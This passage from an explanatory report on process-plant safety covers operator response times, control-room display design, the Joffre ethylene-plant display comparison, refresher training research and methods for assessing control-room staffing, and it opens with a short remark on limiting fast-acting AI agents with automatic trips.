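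Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different faults. When a fault takes seconds, an operator is not an effective safeguard, so nothing is lost by leaving the response to a tested automatic trip. When a fault develops over hours, people can contribute information that the software lacks, such as the fact that the previous shift closed a valve. AI agents that act within a few minutes are the difficult case, because they are too fast for an operator to check and, unlike a trip, too complicated to test against every situation.

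For such agents, a company should count operators as a safeguard only if drills show that they can find and stop a wrong action in time. If they cannot, the engineers and managers who set the agent's limits are responsible, and the trips beneath it must protect the plant from any command the agent can give.

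## Displays, practice and staffing that keep operators able to act

Companies can leave the fastest faults to automatic trips, but operators still have to deal with the slower ones. Better displays, regular practice and adequate staffing can each improve a different part of the operator's response.

| Remedy | What it mainly saves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Overview screens | Time to detect | Small deviations anywhere in the plant are visible before an alarm |
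| Trends and predictions | Time to detect, and repeated corrections | Operators see where a reading is heading and which changes are still taking effect |
| Ecological displays | Time to understand | Operators see whether the readings fit together physically |
| Practice | Time to understand, and errors in acting | Operators recognise faults and know how the plant responds |
| Enough staff | Delays at every stage | Somebody is present, free to act and close enough to the equipment |

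Saving a few minutes can greatly reduce the share of responses that come too late. In the invented distribution with a median response time of four minutes, 10% of responses miss a ten-minute deadline. Five more minutes of warning would reduce that share to 3%. If operators instead responded a quarter faster, it would fall to 4%.

### Seeing the whole plant and where it is heading

Most control-room screens show readings as numbers on a diagram of the equipment, and operators have to remember what each number should be. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* describes visits to three refineries with different control systems. The systems supplied data but did not help operators combine it or make decisions.

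An overview display keeps the whole area in view on screens reserved for it. It can show each important reading as a marker that sits in the middle of a bar when the reading is normal. One marker out of line among 40 is much easier to spot than one abnormal number among 40. Using strong colours only for abnormal conditions can make them stand out even more.

Some of these ideas come from the old wall panels. Errington, DeMaere and Wade (2005), in *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface*, recall that operators used to pull a controller partly out of the panel when it was in an unusual mode, so that they would remember it during the shift and the next crew would notice it. In 2000, the Canadian company NOVA Chemicals introduced screens at its Joffre site that mark such controllers in magenta. This marking might stop an operator from changing a set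 value on a loop that a colleague has left in manual.

A trend display shows how a reading has changed over time. A tank level of 62% may be harmless if it has been steady all night but worrying if it was 50% ten minutes ago. A predictive display extends the trend into the future. The simplest method estimates the time left before a limit is reached by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. This works well for a tank that fills steadily, but it would greatly overestimate the time left in an overheating reactor, which warms faster and faster. Predicting the reactor's temperature requires a model of the reaction.

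Predictions can also prevent operators from correcting the same error twice. On the furnace where a fuel change takes ten minutes to appear, the display could show that the oil will reach its target temperature without further action. If the fuel valve is partly stuck, the prediction will be wrong because it is calculated for a valve that works normally. A growing gap between predicted and actual temperatures would then be an early sign of the fault.

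### A leak that no alarm reports

An ecological display shows graphically how readings are physically related, such as through the balance of mass or energy. Whatever enters a tank must stay in it, flow out or leak, so the display can show whether anything is missing.

For example, an operator is slowly filling a tank that is five metres high and has a floor area of 20 square metres. The tank starts 30% full, with 60 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 50 flowing out, so the level should rise by 0.5 metres an hour. As filling begins, a pipe at the bottom starts to leak six cubic metres an hour. The level still rises, but only by 0.2 metres an hour, and every reading is within its limits.

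After half an hour, 30 cubic metres have flowed in and 25 have flowed out. The level has risen by 10 centimetres, so the tank holds only two cubic metres more than before:

missing liquid = inflow − outflow − gain in the tank = 30 − 25 − 2 = 3 cubic metres

If each flow meter is accurate to within one cubic metre an hour and each level reading to within a centimetre, measurement error could explain at most 1.4 cubic metres, so the rest must have gone somewhere else.

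An ecological display could show inflow and outflow as two side-by-side bars with a line joining their tips. The slope of that line would show how fast the level should be changing, and a second line would show how fast it is actually changing. If the lines didn't match, the operator would see the difference without doing any arithmetic.

An ordinary low-level alarm would come much later. If, after three hours, the operator cut the inflow to 50 cubic metres an hour as planned, the level would be 42% instead of the expected 60%. It would then fall by six percentage points an hour and trigger the alarm at 20%, six hours and 40 minutes after the leak began. By then the tank would have lost 40 cubic metres.

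The display cannot distinguish a leak from a faulty meter, but either one gives the operator a reason to investigate. It needs a meter on every inlet and outlet, because liquid that leaves through an unmetered bypass looks the same as a leak. A display like this could have shown that the column at Milford Haven was overfilling.

Laboratory studies have found that ecological displays can improve monitoring and control. Professional operators using them on an industrial petrochemical simulator also completed trials faster. But the benefit depends on the situation, and few experiments have used full-scale simulators and experienced operators.

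### The ethylene-plant comparison

Complete control-room displays were compared at NOVA's Joffre site in 2004. The site's newest ethylene plant had screens based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, the industry group that also surveyed alarm rates. Four upper screens showed an overview of the whole area. The lower screens showed a unit, a more detailed view of part of it, and trends, in views that did not overlap. When operators selected a controller, its details and recent history appeared automatically.

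The site's older ethylene units had traditional screens, each showing one window at a time. Both groups had eight screens, so the difference was in how they used the space. According to Jamie Errington's article *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006), 10 operators used the traditional displays and 11 used the ASM displays. All were volunteers with several years of experience with their own plant's displays, and they worked on that plant's training simulator. Plant experts chose matching faults for the two simulators from past incidents at the site.

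| Result | Traditional displays | ASM displays |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a fault | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Faults dealt with successfully | 70% | 95.5% |
| Faults noticed before the first alarm | 10% | 47.7% |

These percentages are consistent with four faults per operator, which would mean the ASM group noticed 21 of 44 faults before an alarm and the traditional group noticed 4 of 40. Each operator faced nine faults, but the published times cover only four, so it is harder to judge how typical those four were.

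Errington and colleagues used an 80% confidence level, which is more lenient than the usual 95%, but the difference in time would also have passed the stricter test. Their published statistic implies that chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 0.3% of the time.

The more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign operators to the displays at random. The two groups came from different plants, one about 20 years newer, and operators at the new plant had trained extensively on simulators before it started up. The researchers tested operators' plant knowledge and recorded their experience, and Errington describes the groups as equally skilled. Even so, some of the gain could have come from the plant or the training. The new displays also differed in many ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the overview, the trends or the better layout helped most.

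The ASM Consortium and NOVA funded the study, and both had an interest in its success. Honeywell, which sells control systems, leads the consortium. The researchers also estimated that the displays could save a plant about $800,000 a year, but they based the estimate on the same simulator results and the costs of past incidents, so it has the same weaknesses.

The results are still encouraging because the operators were professionals and the faults were realistic. A stronger test would randomly assign new operators to one display or the other and train both groups for the same time. It would also check for side effects, since nuclear crews with displays of an automated procedure became worse at noticing process deviations.

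### Errors that a display can cause

A display can also lead operators to do the wrong thing. In the *Managing the unexpected* experiment at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, 92 people operated a simulated formaldehyde plant, and fewer people let the reactor overheat when they had rationalised alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the mistakes they saw during that experiment in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*.

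Participants trained for an hour and then dealt with three faults, using procedures on paper, on the screen, or on the screen with AI advice. In the first, the pressure controller on a methanol tank failed, and they had to operate a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the valve itself failed and they had to switch to a backup. In the third, which caused the alarm flood, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed.

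One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window; both buttons were blue. Written procedures did not always give a waiting time after an action, so participants were tempted to act again immediately, which can make a slow process oscillate. During the third fault, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none completely ignored the others.

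Many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to read a procedure properly. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI. This may help explain why AI advice made no significant difference to errors in the alarm flood, when people have little time to read a second set of instructions and reconcile it with the first.

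Amazu and colleagues describe these mistakes but don't count most of them, and professional operators might make fewer. Still, a misplaced button is easy to correct, and designers can find such problems by watching a few operators use the display before it goes into service. One of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, a Danish company that sells software for building AI models of this kind.

### Keeping skills in use

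Manual skills fade when operators don't use them, and displays do not restore them. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control part of the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Fifteen minutes a shift would give an operator who works 180 shifts a year about 45 hours of practice annually. The company could choose loops where clumsy control would do little harm and leave the trips active. Operators would keep their feel for how far to move a valve and how long to wait, but they would practise only while the plant was running normally.

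If manual control during each shift is impractical, Bainbridge says, the company has to provide simulator practice. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators who must react quickly and accurately need a realistic one. A picture of the control panel is enough for practising faults that operators can recognise from steady readings, provided they have time to wait for those readings. They need a moving simulation to practise recognising faults from changes over time.

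Frank and Kluge (2018), of the Ruhr University in Bochum, Germany, tested what kind of refresher works best in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* They ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. The students learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant in three or four minutes, using procedures of at least 13 steps. In the first experiment, the order of the steps was fixed. In the second, the later steps depended on a temperature. In the third, students had to fit a second sequence of steps into the first.

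| Week | What the students did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone trained for two hours |
| 2 | One group practised again, one took a skill test, one rehearsed without touching the simulator, and one had no refresher |
| 3 | Everyone started the plant without help |

In all three experiments, refreshers reduced the number of mistakes in the third week, and repeated practice reduced them most. Frank and Kluge did not find that a test worked better than more practice, although research on learning from texts had suggested it would. Each experiment had about 20 students per group, so it could easily miss a difference between two methods of less than about 0.9 standard deviations. The three experiments together are better evidence that refreshers help than that any one kind is best.

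In two experiments, each with 68 people, Kluge and Frank found that practising a procedure again and demonstrating it in a test both helped people retain it, but the test required more mental effort. Practice therefore seems a sensible default for a plant start-up that operators rarely perform, and a company can still use tests to identify operators who need more practice.

Operators need a different kind of training for faults than for fixed procedures. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (2010), Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues trained students for five hours on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The first group practised step-by-step responses to five faults. The second practised the same faults while shifting its attention between controlling the system and diagnosing the fault. The third did the same, but the instructor sometimes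 froze the simulation, asked what was happening and what would happen next, and discussed the answers.

The researchers tested the students immediately, after two weeks and after six weeks, and 40 of the 48 completed all the tests. Students who had drilled were better at diagnosing the faults they had practised, but training with frozen simulations helped students diagnose new ones. A company that only drills its operators on known alarms may therefore prepare them poorly for faults that designers did not foresee. However, each group had only 13 or 14 students, so the result needs repeating with operators.

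In both sets of experiments, the gaps between practice and testing were much shorter than the gaps between practice and use in a plant. Frank and Kluge tested students a week after the refresher. Bridges suggests that, at least at first, a site may need to drill each operator once a year on every alarm whose response counts as a protection layer. An operator drilled once a year has to retain the skill about 50 times as long as those students did, so the experiments do not show whether one drill a year is enough.

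Annual drills also take a lot of work. A site with 20 operators and 50 such alarms would need 1,000 drills a year, or 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Bridges wants operators to practise until the response is second nature, because they will often have no time to look up the procedure. After the first year or two, the site could save time by replacing some drills with expert judgement, but operators would then get less practice.

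Training should also include failures of the automation. Students who had seen a diagnostic aid miss alarms in training learned to distrust only its alarm function. Operators therefore need practice with each kind of failure, including missed alarms, wrong advice and a controller that masks a leak. Bainbridge warns against creating extra computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system. A simulator avoids most of this problem, since operators expect an instructor to introduce faults.

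Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and even when engineers can foresee a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge concludes that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Such strategies include checking whether the mass balance still holds and undoing the most recent change if this is safe. At Toledo, operators could have stopped the naphtha by closing the valve they had recently opened.

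Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because reliable automation gives operators little practice in their daily work.

### Testing whether a crew can cope

Even with skilled operators and good displays, a plant needs someone in the control room to respond. In *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, Brabazon and Conlin (2001) set out a method for finding staffing weaknesses like this. HSE commissioned it because chemical companies were cutting their operating teams. In its *Human factors* guidance on staffing levels, HSE calls the method essential for assessing staffing before and after a change.

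The first part of the method tests whether the crew can physically detect, diagnose and recover from a serious fault in time. A team that includes control-room operators picks the worst scenarios, judged by both their consequences and the workload they create. For each, the team works through up to eight decision trees made up of yes-or-no questions. The trees rest on six principles:

- Skilled operators supervise the process continuously.
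- They have few distractions.
- They can find and understand the information they need.
- They have reliable communication with people outside.
- Anyone whose help they need can arrive in time.
- Other people handle tasks such as calling the emergency services.

If the vapour line on the xylene column shuts, the column's pressure reaches the design limit ten minutes after the alarm. Suppose the only operator sometimes goes outside for up to 15 minutes. The team would ask how the operator would learn of an alarm while outside, whether the pager or siren is reliable and has a backup, and what happens if the operator falls or is held up by another problem. The site fails the team's assessment if it doesn't have good answers to these questions.

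In the second part, the team rates skills and management on about a dozen scales, or ladders, such as fatigue, teamwork, training and willingness to shut down. The lowest rung of the training ladder is informal instruction by colleagues, and the highest is a system that reassesses training whenever the process, the procedures or the staffing change. Sites reach the second-highest rung if all their operators regularly practise major accident scenarios on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise.

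The method does not calculate how many people a plant needs. A site that fails can hire more staff, move tasks to other people, change its procedures or improve the control system. Before a reorganisation, the company should assess its existing arrangements, then revise its plan until the proposed arrangements score at least as well. It should repeat the assessment within six months of the change.

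Brabazon and Conlin tried the method for four days at each working site, using only a sample of scenarios. Staff who had been control-room operators a few years earlier felt too far from the work to complete the decision trees. Managers who once did the job should therefore include current operators when they assess it. The trials showed that companies could use the method, but they did not show that sites that pass have fewer accidents.

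The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), a guide from the British professional body for energy, adds a ladder for automated plant. HSE and oil companies, including BP, Shell and ExxonMobil, helped fund the institute's work. In *Safe staffing levels*, Wright and King (2020) describe the institute's later guidance and point out that the older method concentrates on the control room. The older method does not aim to cover emergency response teams, maintenance staff or all of the operators' other work.

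### When one operator covers more units

One tool in the newer guidance is a timeline, which shows what each person has to do and when. Suppose a dip in the power supply upsets three units, and each needs six minutes of an operator's attention in the next ten. One operator would have 18 minutes of work. Two would still be too few if each unit has to stay with one person. They would have 20 minutes between them, but one would have two units and 12 minutes of work. The company would then need a third operator or have to automate some of the steps.

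Operators also have duties that do not appear on such a timeline. Wright and King give an example in which administration and other tasks take up 25% of each person's time, and they allow one extra person for every four. This is slightly too few, because five people working at 75% do the work of only 3.75. To get the work of four, the site needs 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3 people.

Many companies copy staffing levels from similar sites or judge them by how busy operators are on ordinary days. Neither method allows for the extra work when something goes wrong. Wright and King report major accidents in which a single operator was responsible for three complex units, and others in which fatigue played a part. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people during a start-up, several key operating staff had worked 29 to 37 consecutive 12-hour shifts. The site had also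 not followed a hazard review's recommendation to have two control-room operators for every start-up.

Accident reports rarely name staffing as a cause. Brabazon and Conlin suggest that investigators may treat the number of staff as fixed and blame missed alarms or slow responses instead. They also describe experiments that varied crew size, with crews at the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland and the Halden laboratory in Norway facing five serious reactor faults on simulators.

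With conventional displays, larger crews seemed to perform better, because the extra person could collect readings and carry out tasks. With advanced displays that combined the information, an extra person made little difference to performance. But computerised displays increased operators' workload, especially in the smaller crews, so a company that installs better displays should measure workload before it cuts staff.

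### When the plant moves in seconds

None of these measures can protect a plant that goes from normal operation to disaster in half a minute. Such a plant needs an automatic trip, and spending the money on displays instead would be a mistake. In the invented distribution, 99.9% of responses miss a 30-second deadline, and 99.5% would still miss it if better displays and practice made operators a quarter faster.

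However, many fast accidents begin slowly. The Iberian network collapsed in 24 seconds, but its voltage had been varying for two hours before that. Operators might have reconnected shunt reactors sooner if they'd had a live display of how much more reactive power the network needed to absorb, and had practised responding to it. At Joffre, operators with the new displays noticed nearly half the faults before an alarm. If that advantage carries over from the simulator to the plant, operators will have more time to act.

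This reply does not apply to faults without a slow phase, such as a pump that suddenly stops. A company can also use up the extra time. If a new display gives operators five more minutes of warning, they are no better off if the company then raises the flow through a tank so that it fills five minutes sooner, or assigns them so many more units that they notice the warning five minutes later.
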